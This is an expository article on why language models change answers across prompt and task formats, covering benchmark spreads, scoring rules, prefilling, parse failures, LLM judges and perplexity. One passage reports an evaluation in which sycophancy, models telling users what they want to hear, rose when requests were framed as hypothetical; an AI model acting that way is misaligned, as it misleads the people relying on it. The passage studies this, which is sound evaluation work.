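# Explaining why language models change behaviour across prompt and task formats

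## What format sensitivity is and how large it is

Format sensitivity is a change in a language model's output when the presentation of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. The effect is most visible in benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, because a colon or a line break can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models. It also matters to developers who build software on a model, because they have to pick one prompt template out of hundreds that look equally good.

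Take a simple question, which planet in the solar system is the largest, in five formats.

| Format | Prompt | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The question alone | Any sentence that names Jupiter |
| Multiple choice | The question, then "A. Saturn, B. Jupiter, C. Neptune, D. Earth" | B |
| Instruction | "Name the largest planet in the solar system in one word." | Jupiter |
| Worked examples | Two solved questions about planets, then this one with its answer left blank | Jupiter |
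| JSON, a notation of labelled fields that programs can read | The question, then a request for an object with the single field "answer" | {"answer": "Jupiter"} |

The model needs the same fact in every format and the correct planet stays the same, but the input text changes, as does the first symbol of a correct reply, which may be a letter, a word or a brace. Formats also differ in how much they help the model. Four listed options rule out every other planet, and solved questions show what an answer should look like. Switching from free text to multiple choice therefore changes the task a little as well as its appearance, while switching from "Answer:" to "ANSWER:" changes only the appearance. Here, "prompt format" means separators, template, casing and layout, and "task format" means how a task is posed and answered, as in the table. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models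 with Multi-Format Training* (2026) uses a similar design, with matched multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of each question.

### From prompt to answer

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information to a position from earlier positions, in proportions called attention weights. A colon is also a token, so attention heads can copy information from it to every later position.

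At the last position the model turns the final hidden state into logits, one score for every token that could come next. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the logarithm of $p_i$ is the token's log-likelihood. The log-likelihood of a longer string is the sum of its tokens' log-likelihoods, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 make a string with probability 0.4 and log-likelihood −0.92. In greedy decoding, the model repeatedly appends the most probable next token to the text, so one different token early on can change the rest of the reply.

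Suppose the letters A and B have logits of 5.0 and 5.1 and all other tokens are negligible. Softmax gives A 47.5% and B 52.5%, so greedy decoding produces B. If a different separator raises A's logit by 0.2, the percentages swap and greedy decoding produces A, although each probability has changed by only about five points. Had the logits been 5.0 and 8.0, the same change would have lowered B from 95.3% to 94.3%, and the answer would still have been B.

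A benchmark adds up many such cases. If a format raises the logit of one label on every question, all the near-ties flip towards that label, and accuracy can collapse on a task where the model separates the labels only weakly. But near-ties cannot explain all format sensitivity. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a problem also broke answers that eight open models had been confident in.

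### The measurements of 2023

The figures that most later work cites come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which tested models now far behind the frontier. The paper first defines a grammar of formats. Its basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The grammar joins fields with spaces, line breaks or marks such as a double bar, and it can number a list with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Two formats count as equivalent if they share their structure and descriptors, so only separators, spacing, casing and numbering can differ. Extra rules exclude combinations that people are unlikely to write.

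The researchers applied the grammar to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed within each task. They defined the spread as the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so they treated the search as a bandit problem, in which a limited number of trials must be divided among several options to find the best one. Their method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. At each step, it draws a random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. They used half the evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point of the true spread among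 320 formats, while dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points.

With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A search over 320 formats found a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 had a spread of 56 points on one task. Spreads remained substantial with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). Because the spread is the gap between the best and worst formats tested, testing more formats can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

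Some of the edits behind these numbers are tiny. In the paper's example of LLaMA-2-7B classifying stereotypes, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the researchers ranked the valid answers by probability. When they checked the beginning of the generated text instead, the version with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%. So the direction of a format effect can depend on how the model's answer is determined.

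Format sensitivity comes partly from replies that contain no valid answer. Under the text-matching score, the correlation across formats between accuracy and the share of valid replies ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, depending on the model. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 140,000 replies from four instruction-tuned models, where differences in accuracy depended largely on whether a program could parse the reply.

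Which format worked better also depended on the model. When one format beat another in LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so in LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B agreed on 56% of pairs, and even Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version agreed on only 61%. Comparing models with a single fixed template may therefore favour one of them.

### How large the effect is in newer models

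The best models have become much less sensitive to small changes in layout. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost under the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Padding (spaces, quotation marks, line breaks) | Typos and other word-level edits | Paraphrase |
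|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.87 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.65 | 7.49 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.47 | 8.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.61 | 9.42 | 0.00 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones. Their figures support this for typos but not for padding, which is closer to a pure change of format because it doesn't damage words. With padding, the two commercial models lost less than 2 points, while the six open models lost between 5 and 22. A single edit changed the ranking of those open models in 63% of cases. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that smaller models are more sensitive than larger ones, and that almost all instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than their base models.

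Average scores change even less for models that reason at length before answering. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using a bare prompt, a prompt with an expert persona and a prescribed method, and a prompt that demanded only the answer letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% across the prompts, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this close to 100% have little room to vary, but QwQ-32B was just as steady at about 93%, and a small model at about 57% also showed no significant difference.

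Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares four libraries for running benchmarks and finds that each uses a different template for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. One writes "(A)" where another writes "A)", and some put the instruction on how to answer before the question while others put it after. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% across various prompts and sampling temperatures, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

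A model's average accuracy can stay steady across wordings even when many of its answers change. Thakur and colleagues counted these changes using about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all eight models and three benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share solved in every wording. This gap is not comparable with the 2023 spreads. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of 21 wordings, with independent errors, has a spread of zero but solves only 34% of problems in all 21.

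The effect of a format depends on the question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, attributes 54% of the per-question variability in four open models to the interaction between template and question, and finds that one template is rarely the best or the worst for every question. Which format works better also still differs between newer models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), giving a respondent's income as a bracket moved GPT-5.4-mini's predicted answers to one survey question further from the real distribution and moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's closer to it.

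Changing the task format still has a large effect on scores, even for frontier models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 670 atmospheric science problems twice, once with four options and once with a request for a program that computes the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% and 49.6%. After the researchers corrected for lucky guesses, loosened the numerical tolerance and removed faulty answer keys, gaps of 12 to 27 points remained across the models they compared. Much of the gap arises because the options help the models, which would often compute a wrong value and then pick the nearest choice. On a related set of problems from the same group, rewording alone made no significant difference. The gap is smaller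 when the task is to recall professional knowledge. In *ORQA* (2026), scores on 480 questions fell by about 7 to 9 points without options, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked in the same order in both formats.

Worked examples can also lower accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could identify which of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. The model scored 92.9% with the instruction alone and 53.9% when the prompt included solved examples. With the examples, it answered "yes" to nearly every clause, a pattern that a uniform push towards one label would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored above 87% with the examples. The result covers one task and comes from a company developing a rival, rule-based system.

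There is little evidence on format sensitivity in alignment evaluations, which test traits such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes between rerunning the same template, which tests whether a result repeats, and changing the template, which tests whether the measurement is robust. A small experiment in mid-2026 did both, on 14 models from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, with 26 variations in layout, tone and framing. The results were noisy and did not clearly show that more capable models were steadier or that deeper rewording had larger effects than surface edits. In the sycophancy test, though, almost every model's score changed more when the prompt was varied than when it was repeated. Presenting a request as hypothetical also raised sycophancy, with the largest increases in weaker models. The experiment started from only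 seven base prompts across three evaluations, so its results justify testing for the effect but are not enough to estimate its size.

### What counts as an explanation

Some researchers trying to explain format sensitivity want a rule that predicts which format will fail. Such a rule can rest on correlation alone and needs no access to the model's internals. Sclar and colleagues looked for one in the components of their grammar of prompt formats, such as separators and casing, using LLaMA-2-7B. The choice of separator had some predictive value. On 43% of tasks, at least two separators gave accuracies whose interquartile ranges did not overlap, compared with 3% for casing. The effect of one small edit to a format did not help predict the effect of the next. Over two successive edits, accuracy kept moving in the same direction about a third of the time, as it would by chance.

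Another aim is to locate where two runs differ inside the model. The same study trained a classifier to recognise which of ten formats a prompt had, from the last hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B. Using a summary of 100 numbers per prompt, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks. The spread in task accuracy across formats correlated with how well the formats separated on two of those numbers, at 0.42 with one worked example and 0.56 with five. This is suggestive, but different tokens are bound to produce different hidden states, and most of those differences may have no effect on the answer.

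To show causation, a researcher has to intervene. In activation patching, for example, the researcher copies the output of a single attention head from a run that ended in the right answer into a run that ended in the wrong one, leaving everything else unchanged. If the right answer returns, the difference depends on something the head carries, at least for that pair of prompts. The finding may still be useless for predicting how well a model will do with a new template. Patching also requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies do not give to outside users of their commercial models. Sclar and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in 2023, when they could not obtain GPT-3.5's full logits and had to score the text it produced instead.

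## Evidence from scoring: answer letters, answer texts and written replies

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and a benchmark has to turn them into a single answer. The scoring rule it uses can create format sensitivity or hide it. When Sclar and colleagues deleted two colons from a LLaMA-2-7B prompt, accuracy rose under one scoring rule and fell under another. So before looking inside the model for a cause, researchers keep the model and the questions fixed, score the answers in more than one way, and check how much of the difference between formats remains.

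### Three scoring rules

Letter scoring looks at the token that would come directly after the prompt $x$ and takes the option letter with the highest probability:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A, B, C, D\}} P(a \mid x)$$

Scoring answer letters takes little compute, because the model processes the prompt once and generates no text. It always returns an answer, even if the model would have refused the question, because it ignores every token that is not an option letter. But it needs access to token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could obtain them for the 20 most likely tokens of GPT-4o, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or reasoning models such as o3-mini. Most evidence on letter scoring therefore comes from open models.

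Answer-text scoring, or cloze scoring, does without letters. The researcher appends the full text of each option to the question and adds up the log-likelihoods of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, so the raw total favours short options. The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the sum by the number of tokens $\ell_i$ in option $y_i$:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{\ell_i} \sum_{j=1}^{\ell_i} \log P(y_i^j \mid x, y_i^1, \ldots, y_i^{j-1})$$

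If a one-token option has a log-likelihood of −2.0 and a five-token option has a total of −4.0, the short option scores higher on the raw sum. After normalisation by token count, the long option scores higher, with an average of −0.8 per token.

Length normalisation doesn't help with synonyms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", and a worse but more common phrase can overtake it. The researchers' remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "? the answer is:":

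$$\text{score}(y_i) = \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(y_i \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

"Whirlpool bath" is unlikely after both prompts, so its low probability largely cancels out and the score reflects how much the question raises that probability. The table shows the largest GPT-3 model's percentage accuracy under the three versions of answer-text scoring.

| Benchmark | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Relative to neutral prompt |
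|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The model and the questions are the same in every column, yet accuracy differs by 9 to 25 points. No version is best throughout, so none can serve as a neutral standard for judging the others.

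The third rule is to let the model write a reply and then work out which option it chose. A text pattern, a trained classifier, a second language model or a person can do this. Scoring the written reply comes closest to what a user sees, but it adds a source of error, because the program or person may match the reply to the wrong option.

### When the first token and the reply disagree

Suppose the question about the largest planet has the options "A. Jupiter, B. Saturn, C. Neptune, D. Earth". An instruction-tuned model might begin its reply with "The answer is", "Sure", or a bare letter. The table gives invented probabilities for each opening and for the option chosen in the finished reply.

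| First token | Probability | Reply then chooses A | Reply then chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sure | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| B or D | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Letter scoring compares 0.06 with 0.04 and returns C. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and goes on to choose A. To get the probability that the reply chooses a given option $a$, one has to add up all the openings $t$:

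$$P(\text{reply chooses } a) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(\text{reply chooses } a \mid x, t)$$

This comes to 83% for A and 10% for C. Letter scoring picks C because it uses only the 12% of the probability that falls on bare letters. If a different separator swapped the values 0.06 and 0.04, letter scoring would pick A instead, and a benchmark would record a changed answer. Almost no user would notice the change, because the chance that the reply gives A would rise only from 83% to 85%.

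*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such mismatches occur in six instruction-tuned models. The researchers used MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 414 questions from OpinionQA, which is built from public opinion surveys. They asked each question ten times, with the options in different orders. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples to read the survey replies, and it identified the chosen option with 99% accuracy. These are the results on MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter.

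| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Comparing accuracies misses much of the disagreement between the two rules. For Mistral 7B v0.2, they gave different answers to a tenth of the questions, but their accuracies differed by only 0.4 points.

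On the survey questions the mismatch rate reached 66.2%, for Llama 2 7B. Refusals explain part of this, since that model refused to answer up to half of the questions and letter scoring can't detect a refusal written in the model's own words. For Llama 2 70B, the first-token choice was C about 85% of the time when the prompt contained a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. Its written replies were spread more evenly over the options, so in this case letter scoring exaggerated the effect of the prompt format.

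*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested whether written replies are also steadier when the prompt changes. The mismatch rate between first-token answers and written replies ranged from 10.2% for Mistral 7B to 56.8% for Gemma 7B, whose MMLU accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written reply. Part of the problem was the letter's position, since Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:" and the Llama 2 models began with a space. Reading the letter one or two tokens later made letter scoring slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written replies.

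The researchers measured steadiness by the entropy of a model's answers over several versions of the same question:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of versions in which the model gave answer $i$. Entropy is zero if the answer never changes, and 0.47 bits if the model gives one answer in nine of ten versions and another in the tenth. When the researchers shuffled the options, average entropy was as follows.

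| Model | First token | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Scoring the written reply removed about a third of the entropy in the three models with high mismatch rates. It removed none in Mistral, whose replies nearly always began with the letter of the answer they went on to give. Typos and swapped words gave the same pattern at lower levels. The remaining two thirds can't come from reading the wrong token, so apart from occasional classifier errors, the models wrote different answers when the order of the options changed.

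### Prefilling the reply

If letter scoring fails because the model is about to write something other than a letter, researchers can write the opening of the reply for it. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) inserts the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the model's turn and then scores the letters as usual. The model processes these words as its own earlier output, so a letter is the natural next token.

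The study distinguishes two failures that prefilling should reduce. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not an option letter, as when a reply begins "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the first token is a valid letter but isn't the model's choice, as in "A possible answer could be C". Misalignment is easy to count, but the researchers measured misinterpretation only indirectly, by how many different tokens followed a valid first letter.

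Prefilling raised average accuracy across 14 benchmarks for all eight models tested, with gains ranging from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. It also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. However, accuracy sometimes fell on individual benchmarks, as when Gemma-7B dropped from 77.5% to 64.3% on a benchmark of moral stories.

Llama-3.1-8B's results on MMLU show that misalignment can be very common and still lower accuracy only modestly. The model's most probable first token was a valid answer letter on only 9.5% of questions without prefilling, and on 99.3% with it. Letter scoring, which compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, was 63.1% accurate without prefilling and 68.4% accurate with it. The model therefore ranked the letters nearly as well without prefilling, even though its most probable first token was usually something else.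 Gemma-2-9B ranked the letters poorly without prefilling, and adding it raised MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1%.

Prefilling changes the prompt as well as the scoring, because it adds words to the text that the model reads. An ordinary instruction in the prompt to answer only with one of the options produced about 23 points of Gemma-2-9B's 26-point gain. The same instruction lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, whereas prefilling raised it to 66.0%. The gains therefore show that accuracy recovers when a letter is the expected next token. They don't show whether the scoring captures the same answer more accurately or the changed prompt improves the answer itself.

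### Letters or answer texts

Letter scoring and answer-text scoring suit different tasks. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 22 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt and with answer-text scores normalised by length.

| Benchmark | Letter scoring | Answer-text scoring |
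|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (resolving an ambiguous reference) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Scoring answer letters works better on exam-style questions, some of which make sense only when the options are visible, such as those beginning "Which of the following". Scoring answer texts works better when the task is to continue a passage, which resembles what models do in training. Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the match between task and format. But their comparison changes the prompt as well as the scoring. The prompt for letter scoring lists the options, while the prompt for answer-text scoring contains only the question or passage, so the model can't compare the options. The 36-point gap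 on ARC-Challenge combines the effects of both changes.

On HellaSwag, a low letter score may not mean that a model is bad at the task. Without examples, Qwen3-14B scored 26.9% with letters, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 76.3% with answer texts. A single worked example raised its letter score to 87.0%, while its answer-text score stayed about the same at 75.6%. The model could compare the endings well, but only after an example had shown it how to use the letters. With one example, letter scoring gave this model the higher result, although the averages suggest that a continuation task needs answer-text scoring.

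The researchers then trained a small classifier to pick one of the two formats for each question. Training it on their own judgements about sentence structure mostly lowered accuracy, but training it on records of which format had worked for the model gave higher accuracy than using the better format for every question. The average gain was 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. They interpret this as evidence that models have format preferences people can't easily see.

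The classifier's gains may have a simpler explanation. Its input includes "the index of the answer", and if this means the correct option, the classifier could exploit a model's habit of always choosing the same letter by using letter scoring whenever that letter is correct and answer-text scoring otherwise. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose letter scores on HellaSwag and PIQA were close to chance, this strategy would score 83.9% and 90.9%, close to the classifier's actual 83.6% and 91.0%. On WinoGrande it would score 86.1%, well above the actual 78.5%, so the strategy doesn't explain all the results. Still, the gains on HellaSwag and PIQA are weak evidence of a hidden preference. On SocialIQA, a benchmark the classifier had not seen in training, the average gain was only 0.07 points.

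### Replies that a program cannot read

Scoring the written reply has its own weakness, because an answer counts only if the program can find it. Accuracy is then the product of two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{readable}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$$

A format can lower a model's score by making the model answer correctly less often or by making its replies harder for the scoring program to read. If a model gives the right answer every time but the program can read only 60% of the replies, the model scores 60%.

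*Format Sensitivity Index*, the study of 140,000 replies, measured accuracy and readability under five formats: a plain request, JSON, labelled fields, labelled fields between markers, and reasoning followed by an answer. For each of seven tasks and four models, it sampled five replies to each of 200 questions in each format. The format sensitivity index is the spread in accuracy across the formats, and a matching index is the spread in the share of readable replies. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the tasks.

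| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 had the most trouble with JSON. It began 85.3% of its JSON replies with code-block marks, although the prompt forbade them. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and 0.7% were both readable and correct. We can infer very little from these figures about whether Phi-4 knew the answers, but they matter to a developer whose software would reject the same replies because it doesn't strip the marks first.

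To estimate how much of the variation in accuracy comes from unreadable replies, the study fitted a regression that also allowed for the average effects of model, task and format. Readability explained 82% of the variation that those averages did not explain. When the share of readable replies was 10 points higher, accuracy was about 8 points higher. Part of this relationship follows from the scoring, since every unreadable reply counts as wrong. The 82% is therefore an estimate for these models and this program, and it could be very different with other formats or a more tolerant program.

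The experiment also made unreadable replies more likely by cutting off each reply after 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a format that puts reasoning before the answer. On multiple-choice tasks, the program took the first option letter it found, so it could misread a reply that mentioned several options. Unreadable replies can't explain all the differences between formats. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy varied by 2.4 points while the share of its replies that the program could read hardly changed, although with 1,000 replies per format and task, some of that variation may be sampling noise. In some other cases, one format scored higher than another even though the program could read nearly all the replies.

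### Is format sensitivity a measurement artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that scoring is to blame, in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers first with the usual automatic rules, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing log-likelihoods, and then with an LLM judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

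On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. It also fell in older models, from 14.1 to 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B. Hua and colleagues therefore argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to templates came from the scoring method, not from a real weakness that newer models have outgrown.

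The templates may explain why the two methods differ so much. Five of the 12 used for multiple-choice questions ask for a reply such as "The answer is [choice]" or "I have chosen option [choice]", in which the first token should not be the option's label. A scorer that looks for a label directly after such a prompt penalises a model for following instructions. Other templates number the options instead of lettering them. But on a mathematics benchmark, where the program could recognise equivalent expressions, automatic scoring was about as stable as the judge.

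The same study contains evidence that some sensitivity is real. Three people graded the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which Gemma-2's replies were all correct or all incorrect. The other columns give the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under two templates.

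| Benchmark | Rank correlation, log-likelihood | Rank correlation, judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The judge made rankings more stable on all three benchmarks, but they still changed a good deal on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 means that rankings under a typical pair of templates differed by more than one such swap. For almost half of the GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether Gemma-2's reply was correct. Over all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under every template. Hua and colleagues describe this as high agreement, which is fair for a benchmark average, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but on the remaining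 27% at least one template changed whether the reply was marked correct. A few of these changes may come from unclear wording, because the graders marked ambiguous replies as wrong. Switches from one wrong answer to another don't count as changes.

An LLM judge's verdicts may also depend on how its own prompt is written, and *JudgeSense* (2026) sets out to measure this. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge agreed closely with the human graders overall, but less closely on questions about long stories. Some tasks can be checked without a judge or a text pattern. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) runs the programs that models write and compares their numerical output. Ran and colleagues also executed models' programs, but the gap they found between multiple choice and calculation comes from a change of task, not of layout.

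These results support a narrower claim than the one in the title of Hua and colleagues' paper. Poor scoring can explain most of a very large swing in average accuracy, especially when the scoring method doesn't suit the kind of reply specified in the template. It doesn't explain why a model writes different answers when the options are in a different order, or why it gets a hard question right under one template and wrong under another.

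In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) added the sentence "Let me think step by step." to the end of school science questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text. They then scored its answer letters, answer texts and written replies. Letter-scoring accuracy fell from 80.8% to 45.5% when the letters were scored directly after the added sentence, before the model had written any reasoning. Answer-text accuracy rose slightly, from 52.3% to 55.4%. When the model wrote out its reasoning and answer, accuracy was 75.2%, even though 215 of 4,241 replies contained no answer that the program could read. Most of the 35-point loss in letter-scoring accuracy therefore came from reading the letters too early.

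On questions with images, letter scoring was right 83% of the time without the added sentence, even though the letters' combined probability was only about two in a hundred million. Low probability alone therefore doesn't explain why letter scoring fails after the sentence is added. The sentence is a promise to think step by step, so the model should continue with a word rather than an answer letter. It reduced the letters' combined probability about 14-fold, and it also changed which letters were most probable. In one case where C was correct, C had 90% of the probability shared among the letters before the change, and A had 98% after it. When the researchers shuffled the options, letter scoring after the added sentence still picked the first one 94% of the time, whatever it contained. Rescaling the letter probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't change their order, so it can't recover the original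 answer.

The effect varied widely. The same model lost 54 points on a benchmark of diagrams and gained 6 on another, while LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 3 on the science questions with images. Comparing the three scores shows that the failure occurs when the scorer reads the letters immediately after a request for reasoning. The comparison doesn't explain why that request should raise A above C. The experiment also can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, because the first option was always labelled A.

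## Evidence from log-likelihood: how expected the prompt and the answer are

Comparing scoring rules can show that a model favours C after one prompt and A after another, but not why. One proposed reason is that a model may do better with familiar wording, meaning wording that resembles its training text. Training data are hard to search for near matches and often secret, so researchers estimate familiarity from the model's log-likelihoods, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to familiar text.

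### The familiarity hypothesis

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text of $t$ tokens is to a model:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A string of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.58.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, predicted that among reasonable prompts for a task, those with lower perplexity would work better. They first tried counting how often each prompt appeared in the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta, but found exact matches for only 9 of 108 prompts for sorting news articles. So they used perplexity as a stand-in for frequency.

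For each task, they wrote between 4 and 13 prompts by hand and expanded them to roughly 100 to 180 by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and translating them into other languages and back. They computed the perplexity of the whole prompt, including the text to be classified but not the answer, and averaged it over 1,000 examples. The table gives the correlation between perplexity and accuracy across prompts, where negative values support the hypothesis.

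| Task | OPT 1.3B | OPT 30B | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.56 | −0.81 | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | −0.02 | −0.21 | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Emotion | −0.29 | 0.18 | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Offensive tweets | −0.50 | −0.11 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
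| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

Of the 28 correlations, 23 are negative, but their strength varies widely. A correlation of −0.77 means that perplexity accounts for about 59% of the variance in accuracy between prompts, while a correlation of −0.20 means it accounts for 4%. The hypothesis fails for all three OPT models on film reviews.

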